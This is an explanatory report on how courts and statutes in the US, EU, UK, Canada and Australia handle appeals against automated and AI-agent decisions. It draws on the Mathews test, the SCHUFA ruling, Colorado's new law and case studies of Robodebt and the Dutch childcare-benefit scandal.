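The fund has to pay out the $4 million that applicants gain, but it makes sense to count the money as a benefit because they should have had it in the first place. The calculation is still incomplete. It leaves out correct decisions that the reviewers might change for the worse, and it counts every loss as $4,000, even though one person may have borrowed from a sister and another may have lost her home. Eldridge's own family lost its house and furniture after the payments stopped, as Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent.

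The calculation also puts no value on being heard. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw criticised the Mathews test in 1976 for concentrating on accuracy and cost and neglecting the dignity of the person affected. Someone who loses after a fair hearing has still had a chance to answer the case against her. That chance would be hard to value in dollars, and a city that leaves it out of the calculation in effect treats it as worth nothing.

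For an AI agent, the most important factor left out may be that its errors repeat. Caseworkers make different mistakes, so a person who applies again may reach one who decides correctly. A single model may overlook telephone calls every time. If 2,000 people a year relied on telephone calls and the agent wrongly refused them all, they would make up two thirds of its wrong refusals, while the overall error rate remained at 3%. Mathews handles this situation badly because the Court wanted procedures to suit most cases, not the rare exception.

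A single appeal can also be far more valuable when an agent repeats the same mistake. If one woman's appeal led the city to reopen all 2,000 files, it would recover $8 million. But someone must look for the pattern and have the power to act on it. If a reviewer corrects only one file, the agent can make the same mistake the next day. Engstrom (2024) notes in *The Automated State* that individual challenges to benefit decisions do little to fix systemic problems.

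### When courts decline to look

Courts cannot review a decision that the law commits to an agency's discretion, but in Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe (1971) the Supreme Court kept this exception narrow, limiting it to cases where there is "no law to apply". The transportation secretary had approved federal money for a six-lane highway through a park in Memphis, although Congress had forbidden this if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. The government argued that the choice belonged to the secretary alone. The Court disagreed because the statute gave judges a standard to apply, even if applying it required judgement.

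By that reasoning, "serious hardship" and "reasonable efforts" are clear enough standards for a court to review the fund's refusals. Arguing that a $300 award should have been $400 would be harder if nothing in the ordinance guides the amount. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts also leave it to an agency to divide up a lump sum that Congress has provided without further instructions, which might affect a hardship fund.

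Courts scrutinize an agency's decision not to act even less. In Heckler v. Chaney (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs that it had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review a refusal to enforce the law. The Court reasoned that an agency has to choose where to spend its effort, and that it does not use its coercive power against anyone when it declines to act. The presumption does not hold if the statute sets rules for how the agency must choose.

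This matters for software that sorts complaints or selects people for inspection. If an AI agent at a federal agency closes a tenant's complaint about a dangerous building, the tenant may be unable to challenge that decision in court. Engstrom stresses that gaps like this are often deliberate and have nothing to do with the opacity of AI. The hardship applicant is better placed because federal law expressly counts a denial of relief as agency action that courts can review.

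### Clauses that keep courts out

A legislature can also include a clause in a statute that bars courts from reviewing certain decisions. British judges have resisted such clauses since Anisminic v Foreign Compensation Commission (1968). Anisminic, a mining company, had lost property in Egypt after the Suez crisis and claimed a share of the compensation that Egypt later paid. The commission rejected the claim because it misread the rules on who could apply. Under the statute, no court could question the commission's "determination". The House of Lords held that the clause protected only genuine determinations, and that a decision based on such an error had no legal effect.

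Parliament used stronger wording to try to exclude challenges to the tribunal that hears complaints about the intelligence services, even challenges to decisions about its own jurisdiction. In Privacy International (2019), the UK Supreme Court held by four votes to three that the courts could still correct the tribunal's errors of law. But in 2022 Parliament used more explicit language to prevent most challenges to one type of decision by another tribunal, and the English courts have since applied it. A clearly drafted clause could probably shield many of an AI agent's decisions from review too, although a court would look hard for an exception.

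In the United States, Congress can override the presumption in favour of review, but courts require an especially clear statement before they treat constitutional claims as barred. In Patel v. Garland (2022), a man seeking permission to stay in the country had ticked a box on a driving licence application that identified him as a citizen. He said he had ticked it by mistake, but an immigration judge did not believe him. The Supreme Court held that federal courts could not review this finding because Congress had barred review of judgements about discretionary relief, though they could still hear legal and constitutional questions. So a person can lose because of a simple mistake of fact that the courts cannot correct, since the decision as a whole was discretionary.

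A US consular officer's refusal of a visa comes closest to a final decision by an individual official. Supervisors at the consulate check refusals, but courts generally will not review them, and by statute even the secretary of state has no control over an officer's decision on a particular application. If a refusal affects an American citizen's constitutional rights, a court may ask whether the officer gave a "facially legitimate and bona fide reason" (Kleindienst v. Mandel, 1972), but it will not look behind that reason.

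In Department of State v. Muñoz (2024), an American woman sued after a consular officer refused her Salvadoran husband a visa. The officer had cited only a provision about people likely to engage in unlawful activity. Officials disclosed during the lawsuit that they believed he belonged to a criminal gang, which he denied. The Supreme Court held that she had no constitutional right to have her husband admitted to the country, so she had no due process claim to a fuller explanation.

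Visa refusals show that a legal system can allow nearly unreviewable discretion on a very large scale. But the courts justify it by the government's special power over its borders and the limited constitutional protection of foreigners abroad. A city could not use either reason to justify unreviewable decisions about a resident who is behind on her rent.

### Reasons from a machine

A person cannot do much with a right of appeal if she doesn't know why she lost. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency that denies a written application must normally state its grounds briefly. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts also expect the agency to give the essential facts behind its decision and connect them rationally to the result. English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but since a 1993 case about life prisoners, judges have often required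 them as a matter of fairness.

An AI agent can easily write a page of reasons for every refusal, but people disagree about whether that page serves the legal purpose of giving reasons.

Engstrom thinks courts should adapt ordinary administrative law to AI. He points out that the law has never demanded anything close to full transparency from government, and that heavier procedures can slow agencies down and favour those who can afford to exploit them. Existing practice partly supports him. In Overton Park, the Supreme Court confirmed that judges should usually avoid asking what an official was thinking when there are written findings to examine. Courts also accept readings from breath-testing devices that police officers use but could not explain, so long as someone has shown that the devices are accurate.

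*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how administrative law might adapt. An agency would keep a dossier on the purpose, testing, monitoring and versions of each AI system, and courts would treat it as part of the record. A significant change to the model would count as a change to the rule it applies, and so require a new public process. Judges would base their deference on whether the agency had audited its system properly, rather than on its expertise. These measures would address repeated errors better than case-by-case appeals do, but they would do less for one applicant with an unusual letter, whose refusal could be wrong even if the system had passed every audit.

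The opposing view is that a model's stated reasons are a poor guide to what it relied on. In The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence*, Arvind Salem argues that an agency using a model cannot know whether the model considered a factor Congress had ruled out, such as race, or ignored an important one. Officials can hide their motives too, but Salem thinks courts accept this because human decision-makers are unavoidable, and because oaths, whistleblower protections and civil service rules encourage officials to be honest. Governments can choose whether to use AI, and those safeguards do not work on a model.

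Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, argue that courts should review agencies more closely when Congress has left them broad choices of value, when AI does the substantive analysis, and when rights or safety are at stake. They write mainly about agencies that use AI to make regulations, but an AI agent that chooses payments for people in hardship would meet all three conditions. Their proposal would partly reverse the usual pattern, in which courts defer more to an agency as its discretion grows.

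Existing doctrine can handle some of an agent's mistakes without anyone knowing how the model works. For example, a judge who compares the refusal with the woman's covering letter can see that the agent overlooked her telephone call. But if the stated reasons are sensible and consistent with the file, a judge who reads only those documents will find nothing wrong, even if the agent would not have refused an applicant with a different surname. The court in Overton Park could at least allow for officials to testify about how they had reached their decision, whereas an agent's testimony would just be more text from the same model. However, an investigator can run the same application again under another name, which nobody can do with a human official who has already seen it. The duty to give reasons does not by itself entitle an applicant to that test.

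## What rights do today's statutes give against an automated decision?

If a property company's software rejects someone's rental application, administrative law gives the applicant little help, because the company is not a public agency. Data protection and AI laws fill part of this gap, since they often bind companies as well as governments. They typically require the deployer to tell people that software was involved, explain the result and have a human look at it, but they rarely give them a right to appeal to anyone outside the deployer.

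Most of these laws cover fixed rules, scoring models and AI agents, although the European Union's AI Act excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote. The two leading court rulings concern credit scores. The table compares the main regimes, some of which take effect only after 2026.

| Regime | What triggers it | Notice | Explanation | Human intervention | Can an outside body change the result? |
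|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | Yes | How the system used the person's data | From the organisation responsible for the data | Regulators and courts can enforce the rights but do not usually decide afresh |
| EU AI Act (most high-risk duties from 2 December 2027) | Use of a listed high-risk system in a decision | Yes | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Oversight by the deployer's staff | No new appeal |
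| EU Digital Services Act | An online platform restricts content or an account | Yes | Reasons, including any use of automation | Platform staff supervise complaints | A dispute body can recommend a change |
| EU Platform Work Directive (national law due by 2 December 2026) | Software takes or supports a decision about a platform worker | Yes | Yes, in writing for serious decisions | A human must decide on account closures; the platform reviews on request | Through national courts and dispute procedures |
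| UK Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Yes | Information about the decision | From the organisation responsible for the data | As in the EU |
| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | AI is a principal basis for a high-impact decision | Not required | Not required | Timely human review, "when appropriate" | Only through existing appeals |
| Colorado (from 1 January 2027) | Software materially influences a decision in a listed field | Yes, but a public posting is enough | The software's role, within 30 days | From the deployer, if "commercially reasonable" | No new appeal |
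| California's SB 947 (from 1 July 2027, if signed) | An employer relies solely or primarily on software to discipline or fire | Yes | Access to data | A human must corroborate the decision | Through the state's Labor Commissioner |
| Canada's federal directive | Software makes or assists an administrative decision | Yes, above the lowest impact level | Yes, in more detail as impact rises | A human makes the final decision at the two highest impact levels | Only through existing appeals |

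### Europe's prohibition

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) gave its main ruling on the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. The court read the article as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if the person never objects.

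Three exceptions allow an organisation to automate a decision fully if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, Article 22 gives people the right to obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. It doesn't list those rights for decisions that a law authorises, but the CJEU held that the authorising law must provide them too. Public agencies will often depend on this third exception. A European city, for example, could leave its hardship fund to an AI agent only under a law that authorises this and provides those rights.

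The rules are stricter for automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. Such decisions require explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, along with further safeguards. A scoring model can avoid sensitive data if its input form has no field for it, but an agent that reads letters will encounter it often, for example when an applicant explains that she lost shifts because of chemotherapy.

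SCHUFA is a German company that predicts whether people will repay loans by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

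The CJEU rejected that argument and held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. If the CJEU had accepted the argument, OQ could not have obtained a proper explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one, because it had decided nothing, and the lender would not have had the information.

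A decision can therefore fall under Article 22 even when a bank employee is involved. It is less certain how the ruling applies when one organisation both produces the score and makes the decision. If the city's own software recommended refusals and its own clerk signed them, nobody could argue that a split between two companies had left the applicant without an explanation. But the CJEU was also concerned that organisations could avoid the prohibition by treating the score as only a preparatory step, and that concern applies equally to the city.

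The case also shows that enforcing these rights can take years. OQ complained to the data protection regulator in the state of Hesse in October 2018. It rejected her complaint in June 2020, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. The German court then still had to decide whether national law validly authorised the scoring. SCHUFA said it had already erased her score.

### What must an explanation contain?

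In a second case, a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's account of the Austrian court's findings, the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good. The profiling behind the refusal, however, had rated her as unable to pay even €10 a month.

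The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A company cannot satisfy this by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the computation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling people how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, a company might explain that it would have accepted the customer if she had missed one payment instead of three. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

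This standard is hard for an AI agent to meet because its stated reasons may not match what produced its answer. A city could get closer to meeting it by rerunning the application with one fact changed. If adding a formal letter to the landlord turned the refusal into an award, the applicant would learn something she could use. But the agent may give different answers to the same file, so the city would have to run each version several times, and it could still miss the fact that mattered.

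The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a right to explanation that covers decisions people make with the help of AI. Under Article 86, a person significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most uses on the Act's high-risk list, which includes public benefits, credit and employment. It doesn't entitle the person to have the decision changed.

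Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the person supervising it can understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign this supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. The Act also requires logging, which matters for later review.

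These duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, the parts of the Act that contain Articles 14 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the high-risk list and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

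Article 86 is in a different part of the Act. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that the Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026, so the right to an explanation appears to apply already. However, the article that classifies the listed systems as high-risk is among those postponed. A deployer could argue that no listed system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, and that the right therefore covers no systems before then.

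### Britain replaces the prohibition with permission

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU. On 5 February 2026 the government brought into force Articles 22A to 22D, which replaced Article 22. Previously, organisations needed explicit consent, contractual necessity or legal authorisation to fully automate a significant decision. They may now rely on most of the ordinary grounds for processing data, including their own legitimate interests, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* (2026).

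Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. Article 22B keeps the strict conditions for sensitive data. Article 22C requires the organisation, for all significant automated decisions, to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows ministers to make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement or a significant decision, and to vary the safeguards in Article 22C.

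The government thought the old rules were too complex and discouraged useful automation. The consent exception gave people little protection, since someone who urgently needs a loan will tick any consent box the lender presents. But the contract exception made a company show why it needed to leave the decision entirely to software. The new law mostly relies on the affected person to notice and contest a bad decision.

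The change may be smaller than it looks for AI agents, because the old restrictions still apply to decisions based on sensitive data. A British insurer could now more easily automate a decision based on postcode and payment history, but an agent that reads customers' letters would still need a way to handle any that mention a diagnosis. If the insurer told the agent to ignore such passages, the agent might miss the best reason for treating a customer differently.

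British and EU law may also diverge on credit scores. The SCHUFA ruling came after Brexit, so British courts may consider it but do not have to follow it. A separate EU omnibus proposal on data law would clarify the EU's rules on automated decisions, but Travers Smith does not expect it to bring them into line with Britain's.

### What happens when a human signs?

Travers Smith explains that a decision falls outside the British rules if a human reviews it and has discretion to change it, rather than simply approving the machine's output. This distinction is reasonable, but it can be hard for the affected person to tell which kind of review she got. Suppose the hardship fund's agent recommends 20,000 refusals a year and a clerk spends 90 seconds on each. The reviews would take 500 hours, less than a third of one official's working year. The city could then claim, at modest cost, that a human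 had made every decision.

A court might reject a claim of human involvement, as the Amsterdam court did when Uber relied on its staff's role in closing drivers' accounts. But an applicant sees only the clerk's name at the bottom of the letter and does not know how long the clerk spent on her file. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, which helps once a regulator or court is involved, but someone first has to suspect a problem and complain.

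Other rules avoid this difficulty by applying even when a human makes the decision. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has governed federal departments since 2019, covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it. A department must assess each system's likely effects and assign it one of four impact levels. A system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher levels, where the effects are serious and hard to reverse. Departments must also explain adverse decisions and tell people what recourse they have. But the directive is an internal government policy, so it doesn't create a new tribunal or a general right to sue.

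In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies. The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety, whether or not a human oversees the decision. Agencies must test such AI before use and monitor it afterwards. They must also give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", and may use existing appeal procedures for this.

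An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements for a particular system. The memorandum replaced one from 2024 that had also told agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them. Without that notice, someone may not know that the memorandum applies to her. Such memoranda direct agencies, and a private person generally cannot enforce them in court.

Colorado has gone further than any other US state in defining when software influences a decision enough to trigger rights. Its 2024 AI law faced a long political dispute and never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, which will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by Elon Musk's x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

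The rights in Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* apply when software "materially influences" a decision about housing, jobs, education, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or recommending. If the fund's agent recommended a refusal and the clerk followed it, the recommendation would meet this test even though the clerk signed the decision.

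The law has many exceptions, though. It does not cover content moderation or technology for preventing fraud and money laundering, which excludes many of the reasons companies give for closing accounts. Its employment provisions cover only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so a driver whom a platform treats as a contractor may have no protection. The law may not cover the hardship fund either. It lists public benefits among its fields but defines a deployer as a person "doing business in Colorado", which may not include a city giving money to its residents.

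California's legislature passed a narrower bill, SB 947, on 31 August 2026. The bill would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker. An employer that relies primarily on such a system would also have to arrange human review, notify the worker and give access to data, according to *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The sponsor's announcement, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026), describes the bill as the first law of its kind in the country if enacted.

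The bill needed the governor's signature and would take effect on 1 July 2027, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader version in 2025, objecting that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses using innocuous tools, HR Dive reported. The 2026 bill partly addresses his objection by focusing on discipline and dismissal and leaving out hiring and promotion. It also covers primary as well as sole reliance on automation, so a nominal human sign-off is less useful to an employer.

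### Who takes the second look?

A right to human intervention protects people better if the reviewer is independent of the first decision. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the intervention comes from the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which is usually the deployer. The GDPR does not require the reviewer to be senior to the first decision-maker or to work in a different team. Britain's new law also leaves the intervention to the controller.

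The company that produces a credit score may not be the one that refuses the loan. OQ could ask SCHUFA to have a person review her score, and a correction might help her with the next lender, but only the lender that refused her could reverse that decision. If one of that lender's employees had already considered her application properly, she might have no right under Article 22 to have the lender review it again.

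Colorado's law is more specific about what a reviewer must do. The deployer chooses the reviewer, but that person must have authority to override the decision, be suitably trained, consider the available relevant evidence, and not default to the software's output. The reviewer must also be able to find out the main factors behind the output. Reviewers might not meet these requirements in practice, but a deployer that gives a clerk 90 seconds and no access to the covering letter would clearly fail to comply.

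The deployer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Unlike the *Mathews* test for due process, this wording directly mentions only the business's side. A lender might say that a $40 review is unreasonable for an application that would have earned it $30, even if the refusal leaves the applicant without a car and then without a job. The attorney general must issue rules on the review right by January 2027 and could require deployers to count such losses.

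Colorado also requires a less detailed explanation than Europe does. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the deployer must describe the decision and the role the software played. The person can then ask for the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. She can correct inaccurate facts, but the law does not require the deployer to correct predictions or scores. The statute does not clearly entitle her to know which facts counted against her, although the forthcoming rules might.

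Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. For most violations that can be fixed, the deployer first gets 60 days to fix them. For the first year, the legislature provided $46,190 and assumed the work would take less than half of one employee's time. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that individuals cannot sue companies for violating their rights. The law leaves existing claims intact, including those for discrimination, but someone harmed only by a careless mistake may have no claim.

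The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to giving a company's customer an outside appeal. It applies to online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces, with exemptions for small ones. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account because of what the user posted or offered, it must give reasons and disclose any use of automation. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise complaint handling, and the platform may not resolve complaints by automation alone.

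If this fails, the user can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The procedure costs the user little or nothing, and the body normally has 90 days to decide. If the user wins, the platform pays the fees. But the body cannot impose its decision, which makes it more like an ombudsman than a tribunal. A platform that disagrees can keep the account closed and leave the user to go to court. The body also has no role when a bank closes a current account or an insurer cancels a policy.

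People who work through platforms will have stronger protection under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026. The directive covers decisions that software takes or supports, for the self-employed as well as employees. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

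The reviewer still works for the platform, but the directive gives that person unusual protection. Platforms must give the staff who oversee automated systems the authority to override those systems, and may not dismiss or discipline staff for doing so. This gives some protection to an employee who restores a driver's account against the software's recommendation. Member states must also give workers access to impartial dispute resolution, though its speed and cost will depend on national law. The drivers in the Uber case would have benefited from reasons on the first day and a reply within two weeks, provided that whoever replied had looked at the evidence.

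Most of these laws don't provide an outside decision-maker, but this matters less for decisions by public agencies, because ordinary administrative law may provide one. The hardship applicant could use the GDPR to find out how the agent had treated her letter, then take that information to a tribunal with power to award the money. A bank's customer could get the same kind of explanation, but she would usually have no tribunal to take it to.

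### Australia's two plans

Some Australian laws, including the new disability support law, authorise automated decisions in particular programmes, but no general statute protects people from them. The royal commission on Robodebt called for a legal framework in July 2023. On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to create one. According to Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would require government agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, provide human oversight and override for high-risk ones, and give people a right to a fast review. Bills without government support seldom become law in Australia, so its main effect may be to pressure ministers.

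The government has asked the attorney-general to lead work on a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes this work as one of five AI safety priorities. The stated aim is fair, accurate and transparent decisions, but the government has not yet committed to a right of override or a new appeal.

Meanwhile, parliament has been dealing with individual programmes. The Senate passed a bill to make the aged-care assessment tool support assessors' professional judgement instead of replacing it. By September, according to Chaney, the government had conceded an override, but only where the tool's result is "clearly incorrect". That would help someone the tool had obviously put in the wrong category. An assessor who thought a higher level of care was somewhat more suitable would probably still have to accept its result.

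Either plan would also have to address how little agencies reveal. In January 2026 Australia's information commissioner published a study of the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. iTnews reports that only four disclosed that they did so, and those four did not make clear how. Another nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they made any. None of the 23 published a policy on how they used the technology, so a person they had refused would have struggled to find out whether there was an automated decision to challenge.

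## What went wrong when automated decisions had no working appeal?

In each of four well-documented cases, a government repeated the same mistake across many people who had a formal right to appeal. The cases are the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, Michigan's MiDAS unemployment-fraud system, an algorithm that set home-care hours in Arkansas, and Robodebt, the scheme behind Australia's push for a general law on automated decisions.

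None of the four systems was an AI agent. Robodebt and MiDAS applied fixed rules to wage records, and the Arkansas algorithm used fixed rules to sort people into groups. The Dutch tax office used a scoring model to help choose which parents to check, but officials made the decisions, and most of the damage came from a legal rule that could be applied without software.

### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australian law bases income support on what a person actually earns each fortnight, but tax records usually contain only an employer's total for a longer period, often the whole financial year. According to the royal commission's overview, which appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Department of Human Services used software to compare the employer's total with the income the person had declared. If they differed, the department told the person to go online and explain. If the person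 did not reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as the person's income. It then raised a debt for each fortnight in which the benefit appeared too high.

Suppose a man earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses his job. For the other 13 fortnights he truthfully reports no income and receives a benefit of $550. His employer reports $26,000 without saying when he worked, so the software spreads this evenly over the year, at $1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100, he seems to have been entitled to only $100 a fortnight. The software therefore calculates 13 overpayments of $450 and bills him for $5,850 plus a 10% penalty of $585, although he owes nothing.

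Averaging works only for people whose pay hardly varies. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness for the commission, noted in Austaxpolicy that steady pay is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Officials had used averaging before, but only rarely and usually with the person's agreement. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) records that when the department tested the method in 2014, just over 95% of the averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had worked out manually. That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might be unlawful.

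The government expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years and went ahead without changing the law. Previously, compliance officers had examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for pay details where necessary. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week and left people to disprove the figures. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. (Britain's Post Office put a similar burden on the branch managers it accused because of its Horizon accounting software.) In the department's 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

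The government later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. The scheme saved an estimated $406 million but cost $971 million to run and unwind. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after becoming caught up in the scheme.

### Why tribunal rulings did not stop Robodebt

A person could ask the department to reconsider a debt and then go to the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. But the debt notices did not explain the calculation, so people found it hard to know what to argue. The department had also left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online.

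Some people appealed anyway and won. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He ordered the department to recalculate one person's debt from fortnightly salary records, which it had the legal power to obtain. The department's lawyers found no grounds for appeal. In cases like this, the department followed the tribunal's order for the person who had appealed but kept averaging everyone else's income.

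The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* records a minister telling parliament that the commission had counted 424 cases in which the tribunal found income averaging wrong. If each case concerned a different person, the rulings covered about one in 900 of the people who eventually received refunds.

The tribunal could replace an individual decision, but it could not switch off the software. Anyone who had not appealed depended on the government to apply the rulings more widely. The law required the head of the Department of Social Services to have "due regard" to relevant tribunal decisions, but nobody enforced this duty.

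The government also benefited because the tribunal did not publish its first-tier rulings. People preparing an appeal could not read Carney's decisions, and the department did not tell other tribunal members about them. Not every member adopted his reasoning, and the department took that as permission to reject the adverse rulings and continue averaging.

An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have led to a public ruling. But people whose debts the first tier had set aside had no reason to appeal, so only the government could take the question of legality further, and it stood to lose from the publicity. In 2018 the Department of Social Services dropped an appeal after an internal legal note had pointed out that going ahead would expose the question to the public.

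The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's appeals branch, had not read Carney's ruling. She told the commission that her 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. The volume was a real difficulty, but it doesn't explain why the department did not change course. By 18 May 2017, within about ten weeks of the ruling, Bundy had sent the department's chief lawyer a document with summaries of tribunal cases about the online scheme, including Carney's.

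The Commonwealth Ombudsman could review the whole scheme and began doing so in early 2017. Officials at the Department of Social Services first withheld the 2014 legal advice from the ombudsman, then handed it over with a false account of how the scheme had changed since. (The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) later investigated whether people involved in these and other events had acted corruptly.) The ombudsman's April 2017 report did not question whether averaging was lawful, and ministers cited it for years as proof that the scheme was sound. In 2019 the ombudsman drafted a section on legality but removed it under pressure from the head of the Department of Human Services.

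Most of the people whom Robodebt targeted received their notices after its faults had become public. In its response to the commission, the Australian Government reported 681,292 reviews for the phase that began in early 2017. The department brought in many more staff to handle enquiries but still used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of debts over the next three financial years.

Two applications for judicial review ended the practice. In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to rule on her debt. The department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could decide whether averaging was lawful. It had treated people who won at the tribunal in much the same way. But Masterton's case had led government lawyers to seek an opinion from the solicitor-general, and in June a second woman, Deanna Amato, also went to court.

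On 24 September 2019 the solicitor-general advised that averaged data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The responsible minister learned of this advice five weeks later. On 19 November he announced that the government would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. The government then settled Amato's case, and the court declared, more than two and a half years after Carney's ruling, that the averaged data could not establish a debt.

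The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concluded that "the availability of individual recourse to review could make no impression" on a failure of this size. Its recommendations included publishing significant first-tier rulings on social security and considering a body to audit automated decisions. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, judges that later reforms protect individual rights better but that their potential to counter systemic harm is untested. This seems right, since publishing the rulings would have ended the department's secrecy but would not have forced it to change the software.

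### The Dutch courts agreed with the tax office

In Australia, the tribunal often reached the right answer, but the government ignored it. In the Netherlands, the courts themselves upheld the tax office's harsh reading of the law against parents for years.

The Dutch tax office paid parents an allowance towards childcare, and parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) reports that from 2012 the office treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in forms incorrectly or paid too little of their own share. Officials regarded dual nationality as suspicious and withdrew allowances without giving reasons. From 2013 a scoring model helped select applications for officials to check, and for several years its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

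The "all or nothing" rule was the mistake that ruined many families. Suppose childcare costs €13,000 a year, the allowance covers €12,000 and the mother owes the remaining €1,000, but she can prove only that she paid €900. A proportionate rule would reduce the allowance in line with the missing €100, and she would repay about €92. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she had no right to any allowance for that year and had to repay all €12,000.

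Parents could object to the tax office, then appeal to a district court and finally to the Council of State, the highest administrative court, and many did. But the courts held that the law gave officials no discretion to ask for less than full repayment, however small the mistake or severe the hardship. Under this reading, a mother who convinced the judge that she had acted honestly could still lose.

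In October 2019 the Council of State stopped reading the law as requiring full repayment, although parliament had not rewritten the provisions. The law had therefore allowed a milder reading, and the courts could have adopted it years earlier. If the law had clearly required full repayment, parliament would have had to change it, because judges should not ignore a statute out of sympathy for the person in front of them.

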